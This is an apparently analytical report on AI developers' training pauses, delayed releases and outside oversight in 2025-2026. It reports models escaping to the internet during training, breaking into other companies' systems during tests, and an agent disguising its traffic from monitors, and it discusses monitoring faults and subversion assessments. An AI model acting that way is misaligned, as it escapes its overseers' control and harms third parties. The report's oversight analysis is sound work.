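Suppose half of all competitors have strong safeguards and say so, and 40% of the rest falsely claim the same. Then 71% of these claims are true. If four competitors all make the claim, the chance that all four are telling the truth is only 26%, assuming their claims are independent, which is far from the strong evidence Appendix A requires. If an outside check exposed 90% of the false claims, the chance that four claims that passed it were all true would rise to 85%.

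## Pauses and delayed releases in practice

Between February 2025 and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI held back models or training runs about a dozen times, mostly after the Hugging Face attack of July 2026. These are enough cases to examine whether risk assessments changed the companies' schedules or whether the companies stopped only after accidents.

### Four kinds of hold

A hold on training delays or interrupts the work that makes a model more capable. It lowers the risk that a model escapes during training or that somebody steals a stronger one, but it slows the company's future progress. A hold on internal deployment keeps a finished model away from some or all staff, which protects the company's code and data but slows its research. A hold on general release protects the public from misuse but reduces sales, though the company can still use the model internally. In a partial hold,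 the company withholds some abilities or gives access to only some users.

OpenAI imposed a partial hold immediately after the Hugging Face attack. It stopped using frontier models in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a limited way to run code fairly quickly, then reviewed the affected work case by case.

These holds are easy to confuse. Anthropic's six-week delay applied to pretraining for its next model, but Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, wrote that the company was pausing the release of its latest model. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* lists this delay separately from two other holds, on the general release of some advanced models and on the internal use of another. A delayed release reduces sales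 immediately, while a delay to pretraining does not affect current sales but may reduce next year's.

| What stopped | For how long | Trigger | What continued | Who confirms it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | Almost a week | Staff concern about biological weapons | Sales of existing models | Bloomberg, quoting Amodei |
| Anthropic: general release of Claude Mythos, 2026 | February to June, by Amodei's count | The model's abilities | Internal use, and partners' access from April | Anthropic |
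| OpenAI: research runs with code or internet tools, July 2026 | Varied by workload | Hugging Face attack | Runs without those tools | OpenAI |
| OpenAI: Astra work below new security standards, from 7 August | Varied; much still paused on 18 August | Internal evaluations | Astra work that met the standards | OpenAI |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models meant for release, summer 2026 | Two weeks | Hugging Face attack and Astra's results | Other research | OpenAI |
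| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Too little evidence of alignment | Smaller runs and evaluations | OpenAI |
| Anthropic: riskier training environments and some cyber evaluations, summer 2026 | Several weeks for training | Models broke into outside systems | Other training | Anthropic |
| OpenAI: work on its most capable models, September 2026 | Open-ended when announced | A model reached the internet during training | Work on weaker models | OpenAI |
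| OpenAI: launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, due in October 2026 | Open-ended when announced | Poor results in alignment tests | Sales of GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI and press reports |
| Anthropic: general release of some new models, autumn 2026 | Until misuse classifiers improve | Classifiers below its standard | Other launches | Anthropic |
| Anthropic: full internal deployment of one model, 2026 | While testing continued | Monitoring and controls needed work | Limited internal use | Anthropic |
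| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | A higher safety standard, with no incident | Smaller research projects and launches | Anthropic |

### OpenAI's holds in August

Astra's hold began with test results. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company concluded on 6 August, based on expert assessments and a few days of evaluations, that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. A model reaches that threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal.

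OpenAI announced its conclusion the next day and paused all work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. A White House official confirmed that the company had told the administration it planned to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

This is a good example of an if-then commitment. OpenAI had published its framework in 2023, long before any of its models approached this level. It acted on the threshold within a day, while the evidence was still preliminary.

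The two-week pause in reinforcement learning is harder to attribute to a single cause. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the attack had underscored their urgency. The framework would have required stronger safeguards for Astra even without the attack. But the attack also revealed weaknesses in the clusters where OpenAI trained its other models, and the pause covered the latest models intended for release, not only Astra. According to Fortune, OpenAI had never before paused any AI development over safety concerns.

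OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August and launched Astra on 3 September, four weeks after the finding. It never made the original launch date public, so outsiders cannot tell how long the finding delayed the launch. OpenAI used some of the four weeks to move work into more secure environments, starting with safety and alignment research. That order made sense because the company needed this research to decide when the other work could resume.

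### The withdrawal of GPT-6.1 Astra

After a model escaped to the internet during training on 20 September, OpenAI paused work on its most capable models. Eight days later, news emerged that it had also stopped the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes the decision to safety concerns from OpenAI's researchers and reports that the company wanted to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour.

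This hold is the strongest evidence in the table that an assessment can stop a launch. The model had a planned release month, the tests concerned its behaviour rather than a major new ability, and OpenAI gave up a product it was about to sell. OpenAI had faced a similar choice in April 2025, when it released the sycophantic GPT-4o update despite its testers' unease.

However, the escape probably made OpenAI more cautious. The company had just paused much of its research because of one unauthorised action, so it would have been hard to launch a model with a tendency towards such actions. The same test results might have mattered less in June.

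OpenAI's customers still had GPT-6 Astra, and by late October Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, was looking ahead to version 6.2. So OpenAI may have skipped one version without much delay to the next.

### Anthropic's holds on finished models

Anthropic's first hold in the table was the shortest. In February 2025, just before the launch of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, members of its safety team warned Amodei that people might be able to use the model to make biological weapons. Competitors were rushing to release their own models, and Amodei was closing a funding round that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays a Bloomberg report, says he told the team to take the time it needed. The team tested the model for almost a week, a delay Amodei called painful, and concluded that it was less capable than they had feared. Anthropic then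 released it.

The tests found no reason to withhold the model, but Anthropic could not have known that beforehand, and finding out was worth a delay of only a week. The delay also shows that a developer can resist pressure to launch, though waiting several months during a funding round would have been much harder.

The longest hold was on Mythos. Amodei wrote on X in October 2026 that Anthropic had held the model back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical post on a software blog. Those four months include the six weeks between the first internal use on 24 February and the announcement on 7 April. Any new model needs some testing before launch, so not all of that time was a sacrifice. Anthropic gave up sales and a public lead, but its staff had the model throughout,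 so the company could still use its best model for its own research.

On 19 August 2026, the day after OpenAI announced its pause, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reported Anthropic's claim that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause. Within two weeks, Anthropic disclosed that it had also paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) links that pause to two incidents reported in late July. If the pause began soon afterwards, it was still under way or had just ended when Anthropic made its claim.

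The company later said more specifically that it had suspended some cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. Anthropic may have meant in August that it did not need a pause as broad as OpenAI's, which could be true, but readers would have had little reason to think it had needed any pause.

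In his November essay, Amodei also described the two holds on release and internal use. Anthropic had postponed some launches because its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard" it thought more capable models required. It had also limited its staff's use of another model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. Under continuous assessment, a company should delay a step when the safeguard it depends on falls short, as Anthropic did in both cases.

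### Meta and Google

Meta delayed a Muse model in 2026, and in September its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, cited safety and security concerns. He also implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. On 5 August, Meta had disclosed that a Muse model had broken into another company's systems during a test by Irregular, a security start-up. That accident may have contributed to the delay, but his explanation would fit an ordinary pre-launch assessment equally well.

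Google disclosed on 18 September that Gemini had broken into three companies during a test in May, KTVU reports. It did so only after an inquiry from *The Wall Street Journal*. For four months, the public had no reason to ask whether Google had held anything back in response. At the end of September the company announced Gemini 4 Argon with restricted initial access, and four weeks later Mowshowitz described the model as still in its evaluation period. A limited first release in effect delays access for other users, but companies also launch this way for commercial reasons or because they are short of computing power.

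### Anthropic's prospectus

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must file an S-1, a registration statement that describes its business and risks. Anthropic submitted a confidential draft on 1 June 2026, filed publicly on 26 October and added most of the missing figures on 2 November, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*. It listed on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November at $83 a share. The sale raised $81 billion, the largest initial public offering on record, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

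Wang and Soni (2026) reported in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* that they had seen an early draft of the filing, which described the trade-off between safety and speed for investors. Anthropic wrote that new models increase customers' usage and therefore its revenue, and that no company can stay at the frontier without a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases. It called safety work "resource-intensive" and said the returns were unclear.

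In the public version of its IPO filing, Anthropic warned that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and that pauses in training could delay revenue. It also acknowledged the opposite danger, that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, as CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports.

Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly because investors may sue over an omission. The warnings are therefore weak evidence of how much Anthropic expects to lose by delaying, but they make it hard for a shareholder who has read them to claim later that a safety delay came as a surprise. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) adds that the directors must weigh shareholders' interests alongside the company's public-benefit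 purpose, which gives them further legal room to accept a costly delay.

Mowshowitz drew a gloomier conclusion from the filing. He thought Anthropic was playing down the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and that apart from letting in embedded evaluators, it would not slow down unless the whole industry did. He also thought its core business plan was recursive self-improvement and that it expected to lose to its competitors without it.

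His reading of the incentives seems right, but the same filing disclosed that Anthropic had already delayed a training run on its own. It chose to put off pretraining a new frontier base model for more than a month while it improved its protection against the theft of model weights. A month later it announced a delay of at least six weeks. Anthropic is evidently willing to accept short delays on its own, but nothing it has done so far shows whether it would accept a long one.

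### One delay or two

Tech Trenches treats the delay in the October filing and the one in Amodei's November essay as the same event, presented first to investors as a risk and then to the public as leadership. The lengths of the two delays are compatible, and the run described in the essay was due to start in November, so Anthropic could well have decided on the delay by late October. The stated reasons differ somewhat, as the filing mentioned theft, while Amodei also cited alignment.

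The other possibility is that one delay pushed the run back to November and a second to January. The delays would then total more than ten weeks, and Anthropic would deserve more credit than it has claimed.

If there was only one delay, investors had known about it for five weeks when the shares rose almost 16% on 30 November. This is another reason not to treat the rise as their reaction to the delay.

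On November 30, Amodei announced that the run planned for that month would be postponed to January. The promise of a delay of at least six weeks is more informative than the months alone, because moving a run from November to January could mean a delay of anywhere from about five to 13 weeks. He also said Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

### Accident or assessment

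Accidents clearly caused three of the holds in the table: OpenAI's restrictions in July, its pause in September and Anthropic's summer pause. Assessments caused at least five: those on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Mythos, the Astra work of 7 August, GPT-6.1 Astra and the models whose classifiers fell short. Assessments probably also caused Anthropic's limits on internal use. OpenAI's two-week pause had both causes, and the hold on its largest run may have too.

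These assessments were due because a new model was ready to test or launch. A fixed date, such as the deadline for a Risk Report, does not seem to have caused a pause or delay. This suggests that event triggers have changed schedules more than time triggers have, although regular reports may influence decisions in ways outsiders don't see.

Anthropic's pretraining delay does not fit either category well. Mathur reports that Amodei ruled out both an incident and a credible concern that one had occurred. He did not cite a failed test either. Anthropic decided that the next model needed better security and alignment than the company had, and it raised the requirements before starting pretraining. A developer that plans safeguards ahead of capabilities should do this, but the decision depends on judgement, so nobody can say which result would have let the run start on time.

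The accidents probably influenced the assessments too. Only two of the holds in the table began in the 17 months before July 2026, and both were Anthropic's. The other ten began within about five months after that. Models had become more capable by then, which would have led to more holds anyway. Journalists were also asking more questions, so companies may have disclosed holds they would once have kept quiet. Still, the simplest explanation is that the break-ins made executives take test results more seriously. If so, companies may become less willing to delay releases after a year without an accident.

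Assessment also helped uncover the accidents. Anthropic discovered its break-ins by reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs, according to KTVU, and without that review it would not have known to respond.

### What the holds cost

Amodei says Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for its mission, and he called the pretraining delay a significant concession. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed gives this some support. At that pace, a six-week delay loses as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have in 2025. The actual loss should be smaller, because Anthropic can keep improving its existing models with reinforcement learning.

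The delay would cost Anthropic little relative to its finances. Mowshowitz quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that the company spent more on computing capacity in the first half of 2026 than the $7.3 billion it spent in all of 2025, which means it spent at least $280 million a week. If the delay left a tenth of this capacity idle for six weeks, it would waste about $170 million, or 1% of third-quarter revenue. Anthropic's computing bill has probably grown since then, but the company can use chips reserved for pretraining to serve customers or run smaller experiments. It had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, so a delay of this length does not threaten its finances.

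The staff time involved is easier to estimate. Anthropic first moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from its reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams. It is now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. If 150 people spend the six weeks on this work, they will contribute about 17 person-years of labour. Those 150 people would be only about 3% of the roughly 5,300 employees Anthropic had in September, but a much larger share of those who can train a frontier model.

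This work also makes a delay useful. According to Mathur, Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. A company that stopped training for six weeks and did none of this would resume with the same risks. Anthropic has also said that in a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety. The same figure for a week in December would show whether it had shifted computing power to safety along with staff.

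Meanwhile, Anthropic kept launching products. It released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei had called on the industry to slow down, and announced Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before the listing. According to Dagens PS' Swedish report *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*, the company explained the release of Opus 5.5 by saying that it had called for a slower pace largely because it expected developers would soon be able to train models that fully automate AI research, and that it did not consider existing models capable of this.

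That position is coherent and explains why Anthropic delayed a future model while selling current ones. It also protects the products that bring in money now. Seven weeks after the launch, Anthropic announced that it had met its own threshold for automated research, so the models it was worried about were evidently not far off.

A delayed release costs more in the short run than delayed pretraining, because customers can leave. Nearly a quarter of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from two customers, and many of its largest customers have no long-term contract, Dagens PS reports. But existing investors thought a slower release schedule would not hurt near-term earnings because demand for the current models was strong, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Reportedly Pushes Multi-Trillion-Dollar Market Debut To November*. These investors would benefit from a successful listing, which gave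 them a reason to sound confident.

The third quarter, which included Anthropic's summer pause, also can't show clearly how a pause affects revenue. Revenue grew 45% over the previous quarter, which Mowshowitz considers disappointing for Anthropic. He blames stronger competition from OpenAI, customers' dislike of several Claude models and possibly the season. A pause in training would mostly affect models released in later quarters, and by then its effect on revenue will be hard to separate from other changes.

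### Whether outsiders can check a pause

Tech Trenches asks how outsiders would know that Anthropic had delayed pretraining. They never saw the original November date and won't see the run begin. Anthropic also decides when its own security and alignment are good enough to end the pause.

The main reply comes from the post itself, whose author believes that Anthropic did move something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Investors can sue over misleading statements, and a company about to raise $81 billion would be foolish to invent a delay that makes it look slower than its competitors. American securities law also covers misleading statements that a listed company makes outside its filings, so the risk did not end with the listing.

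This is good evidence that a delay took place, but much weaker evidence of its size. Suppose a company plans to start a run on 20 November, but its engineers privately doubt they can be ready before 11 December. If it moves the date to 1 January, it can truthfully announce a six-week delay, even though the run starts only three weeks later than it otherwise would have. A lawsuit would have to show that the first date was never a real plan. The law is even less help with the end of the pause, since "satisfied with our safety progress" is an opinion and would be hard to prove false in court.

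Holds on release leave more evidence. Partners knew they had Mythos and the public did not, and journalists knew GPT-6.1 Astra was due in October before OpenAI withdrew it. A hold on internal deployment is visible to the staff who lose access. A delay to a training run is partly visible, because hundreds of employees may know the schedule but are not free to publish it. Anthropic's embedded evaluators could confirm the original date and the actual start if the company gives them the schedule and lets them publish what they find.

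## Independent checks on whether developers keep their commitments

Outsiders can check whether a developer's staff followed the promised procedure, whether the company judged the risk soundly, and whether a promised delay took place. These checks are separate, so proof that Anthropic delayed its pretraining run would not show that its safeguards were good enough.

An auditor can check whether a developer followed a procedure mostly by looking at records. OpenAI requires an approved safety case for every research job with an agent, so an auditor could pick 100 jobs at random from the logs and ask to see the approval for each. If 5% of all jobs had no approval, the sample would have a 99% chance of including at least one of them. The auditor needs complete logs and some assurance that nobody has altered them, but doesn't need to know much about AI.

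An evaluator needs far more access to judge whether those safety cases are any good. The evaluator has to test the model itself, preferably at several checkpoints and without its safeguards, and read its raw chain of thought. They also have to inspect the training tasks and monitors and question the people who built them.

To confirm a hold, an evaluator needs the company's schedule from before it decided on the delay and records of how it used its chips during the delay. The evaluator also has to stay for the whole hold, because one who leaves after six weeks cannot confirm that a ten-week hold was completed.

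### Testing from outside and from inside

Most outside evaluators have tested models through an API, the remote interface that paying customers also use. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol this way in June. OpenAI gave METR access to the final model, to a version without guardrails and to the raw chain of thought. But METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff to publish its post.

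Governments have also had trouble verifying developers' safeguards. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute could not properly test the final safeguards on GPT-5.5 after OpenAI said it had fixed a problem. OpenAI said its own outside red-teamers had confirmed the fix, which may well have worked, but the institute could not verify this.

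METR spent three weeks inside Anthropic in March 2026, and its tester found faults in the company's monitoring. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two of them. An agent could change one setting to make its traffic look as if it did not come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A bug also left subagents, the helpers that an agent launches, unmonitored. Both faults were in Anthropic's own systems, so even a perfect test of the model through its API would not have revealed them.

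### The September pledges

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". They would verify that the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of both training processes and finished models. As written, the pledge covers procedure, judgement and holds. Sam Altman promised the same kind of access at OpenAI.

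"Employee-like" access is a loose standard, since most employees of a large company cannot see everything. Charnock and colleagues propose a more precise one, which gives evaluators the same access as staff who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers. A company could refuse a request only for a specific reason, which it would share with the evaluator. They also recommend a continuous presence for evaluators, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a way to raise serious concerns with the board.

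OpenAI soon added its own conditions. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that on 22 September the company published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, including time to fix problems before publication. Delaying publication is sensible for a security hole that an attacker could exploit, but there is much less reason to delay a finding that a safety case is weak.

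### Apollo's assignment at OpenAI

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo says in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six of its people will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their own alignment or controls, or those of their successors.

Apollo will test the four claims about subversion from the earlier example of a safety case, which concern training, red-teaming, internal use and detectability. It will publish one report on the training claim and another on the other three claims. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Apollo will receive material including relevant code and data, and results of reinforcement learning runs with the models' reasoning and rewards. It will also be able to query intermediate checkpoints. OpenAI limits this access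 to agreed claims, models and periods. It may withhold information because of security, intellectual property or technical infeasibility, but not merely because the information is unfavourable.

The publication terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, follow the same rule. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not to remove a finding just because it is embarrassing. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It cannot publish what it learns in conversation with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

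Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that one training task rewarded a model for hiding its mistakes. Apollo can look for the task in the training data and, if it finds it, has independent evidence. If the task belongs to a run outside the agreed scope, Apollo has to ask OpenAI for more access or for confirmation. If OpenAI refuses both, the public may learn that Apollo could not settle a question about training, but not what the engineer said.

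OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can interview, so a particular engineer may never speak to Apollo. Apollo can suggest names. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if anyone else approaches Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. An employee who wants to report a problem would therefore have to do it with OpenAI's knowledge.

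The best feature of the agreement is Apollo's right to describe these limits openly, which it has already used. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's view that the narrowed scope might prevent it from determining whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect this. An inconclusive report would still be useful if readers learn which missing access caused the doubt.

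### Access pledged and access granted

| Assessor | Assignment | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developer | OpenAI selects the staff whom Apollo can interview |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run, a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests after training | Six weeks, and no published results on internal-only models |
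| Goodfire | Analysis of models' internal workings during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

This falls short of Altman's pledge. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by Transluce, one of the assessors, states that Transluce's access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. METR said in October that evaluators of unreleased models should ideally have the code and infrastructure access of an employee who studies similar questions, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the four has access to OpenAI's internal Slack.

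OpenAI answers that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. AI companies also fear that evaluators could carry proprietary information to competitors, Reuters reported in October. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising evaluators, limiting what they can take off the premises, and requiring a cooling-off period before they work for a rival. These measures would protect secrets about as well as a list of approved interviewees, without revealing to the company who wants to talk to evaluators.

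All four assignments concern alignment and safeguards. As Mowshowitz points out, none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which was the first task in Amodei's pledge. METR can search one training run for misbehaviour, but that search would not show whether another run started without an approved safety case or during an announced pause. Transluce comes closest to checking commitments because it will read safety case documents, and for a planned follow-up in early 2027 OpenAI intends to show it how test results inform release decisions.

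The terms for outside evaluators have improved since the summer. METR and Redwood Research each placed one researcher inside OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August to test its monitoring. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. Under the newer terms, Apollo and Transluce can both say when redactions matter to their conclusions.

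Transluce will also give its full findings to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and can take disputes there directly. Because the committee can halt a release, this access may prove more important than anything Transluce publishes.

### Outside review at Anthropic

Anthropic pledged an ongoing arrangement, which is better for verifying holds than visits of six weeks or four months. An evaluator who was already there could have recorded in November when the pretraining run was planned to start, and could watch for it in January. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic, too, has yet to give evaluators all the access it promised.

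Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also requires outside review of its Risk Reports in some circumstances. The company must choose reviewers who know AI safety research well, have an incentive to be candid and have no major conflicts of interest. They see the report with few or no redactions and comment publicly on its reasoning and decisions. When the rule took effect in February 2026, Anthropic said that its models did not yet require a review but that it was already running pilots.

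A reviewer who only reads a report can find weak arguments but seldom false facts. A careful reader of the February report would have shared Anthropic's false belief that its bioweapon filters covered contractors' conversations. Someone who sent a test message through the contractors' system might have discovered the fault in an afternoon.

METR needed only the unredacted report to raise one important disagreement, though. On 5 November it published its doubts about whether Anthropic was still below the company's automated-research threshold, and five days later Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. The timing doesn't prove that METR's doubts led to the announcement, but the public heard those doubts before it heard from the company.

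### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, places its main duties on frontier model developers whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. They must publish a frontier safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a report that summarises their assessment of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They must also send summaries of the risks from internal use to the state, normally every three months, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

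A missing report can delay a launch in California, but no official has to approve the report's contents. Only the attorney general can seek the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. If a week of delay costs a company $100 million, the maximum fine for one violation is less than the cost of a two-hour delay. The publicity and the lawsuit may harm the company more than the fine.

SB 53 requires companies to follow their own frameworks, but it leaves them free to word those frameworks ambiguously. In an early dispute over such wording, the watchdog group Midas Project alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had broken the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI treated the model as High in cyber capability, and its framework seemed to require protections against misalignment at that level. OpenAI replied that it needed those protections only for models that also had long-range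 autonomy. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous but said it was confident that it had complied.

California's attorney general sued OpenAI that November, alleging an "internal culture" that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to ITPro. OpenAI has not yet answered the allegation in court. A lawsuit can force a company to produce internal messages, including the Slack conversations that its embedded assessors cannot read.

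New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires developers to publish a framework and to report safety incidents within 72 hours. It sets up an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The legislature's original version would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version dropped this ban, so New York cannot stop a release under the act either.

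Illinois' SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance, according to Charnock and colleagues. The audit checks procedure, and the auditor could use the sample of 100 jobs described above. But an annual audit covers past conduct, and a model released in January might have two successors by the time the auditor reports on it. The audit is therefore better at improving a company's practices than at holding back a particular model.

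### The European Union's powers

The EU AI Act is the only one of these laws that lets a regulator take a model off the market. Its duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents. It can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that may include source code. It can then require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model, withdraw it or recall it.

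Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $68 billion in annual revenue, Anthropic's rate in the third quarter of 2026, the maximum is about $2 billion. That equals the cost of 20 weeks of delay at $100 million a week, so the threat of a fine is large enough to change a launch date.

Developers can comply by following the Code of Practice, which sets its own trigger points and requires signatories to have qualified, independent external evaluators assess their models. It exempts models similar to ones the developer has already shown to be safe, and developers who search for a qualified evaluator and find none. A company in a hurry could rely on the second exemption while qualified evaluators remain scarce.

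The Commission's power also has gaps. The Commission does not license models in advance, so it will usually act after a release. Withdrawing a model from the European market also does not stop a company in San Francisco from using it in its own research. Regulators will be reluctant to order a withdrawal, because Europe would lose access to a model that people elsewhere could still use, or misuse against Europeans.

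### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". Nobody can fine a company for breaking it or use it to block a release.

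The accord still had some effect. OpenAI said that its embedded assessments support its commitment under the accord to have its safety controls independently assessed. Mowshowitz finds this plausible but notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge of 12 September. Four narrow pilots can satisfy a promise of independent assessment without giving assessors anything close to employee-like access, so the accord may have given OpenAI an easier standard to meet.

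### What liability for harm adds

Liability makes a company pay people it has injured. In the earlier example of a single developer, the company released its model immediately unless it bore more than 40% of the expected harm. Liability raises the company's share, which makes waiting more attractive without requiring an official to decide how many weeks of testing are enough.

Under ordinary negligence law, an injured person must show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. A published framework can help the injured person, because a company that skipped its own procedure will struggle to argue that the procedure was unreasonable. From 9 December 2026, software will count as a product under new EU rules. People harmed by a defective product need not prove negligence, and a court can presume a defect if the maker refuses to disclose relevant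 evidence.

Legal liability works best for common harms with a clear victim, such as an agent that destroys a customer's data. If a terrorist uses a model as one of several sources for an attack, the victims may never be able to prove that the attack would have failed without it. A catastrophe could also cost more than the developer owns.

Liability can even discourage independent checks. Charnock and colleagues list legal exposure among developers' reasons to fear embedded assessments, since an evaluator's report could become evidence in court. Agreeing in advance on how to handle court orders would help a little, but courts could help more by treating a developer's refusal to admit evaluators as a sign of carelessness.

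### One document for the regulator and another for staff

Critics say that developers write one document for the regulator and run the company by another. OpenAI and Anthropic each have two documents. OpenAI publishes its Frontier Governance Framework to comply with the law, alongside its Preparedness Framework. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 and calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. If the regulator can enforce only the compliance document, a company can put modest promises there and put ambitious ones in the other document, where the regulator can't penalize it for breaking them.

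There is also an innocent explanation. Companies would set fewer goals if they could be fined for missing any of them. Anthropic's Roadmap, for instance, would probably shrink to the goals its lawyers were sure the company would meet. California's ban on misleading statements also applies outside the compliance document, so a company may break the law if it claims to be following its voluntary policy when it isn't. It could avoid that problem by changing the policy before breaking it, as long as it announced the change.

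The objection is therefore strongest for commitments that matter most during a race, such as a promise to delay. Readers can test it by checking whether each of those promises appears in the compliance document. If a promise appears only in the voluntary policy, it is a statement of the company's intentions, and a regulator is unlikely to enforce it.

### Assessors who could lose their access

OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who work on its premises, decides on their requests for more access, and has yet to finalise the follow-up planned for 2027. METR is still negotiating the scope of a second assessment. An assessor that depends on a developer for access and future work has a reason to soften its criticism. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more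 than people.

Employees may face greater risks than assessors. OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers who had worked closely with METR on its Hugging Face investigation. According to Mowshowitz, the stated reason involved improperly sharing information in an outside collaboration, and he thinks the dismissals could discourage others from talking to assessors. One of the three, Mikita Balesni, says he had watched auditors bargain for small improvements in access and asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's promise, but nobody had a good answer. All three regard the November terms as a retreat from that promise.

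So far the assessors appear to have acted independently. METR published faults in both companies' monitoring and disputed a central judgement in Anthropic's Risk Report. Transluce accepts computing power, equipment and desk space from OpenAI but no other payment, and it told the public before the work began that its access was limited. These organisations depend on their reputation for candour, which a visibly lenient report would damage. But the public sees only the criticism that assessors choose to publish, and cannot tell how many questions they decided not to press.

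Outside investigators' dependence on developers is partly financial. The AI-assisted analysis in the Hugging Face investigation used roughly $400,000 in computing credits over six days on site. A non-profit could afford few investigations if it had to pay such bills itself, but accepting credits from the developer makes it reliant on the developer's goodwill.

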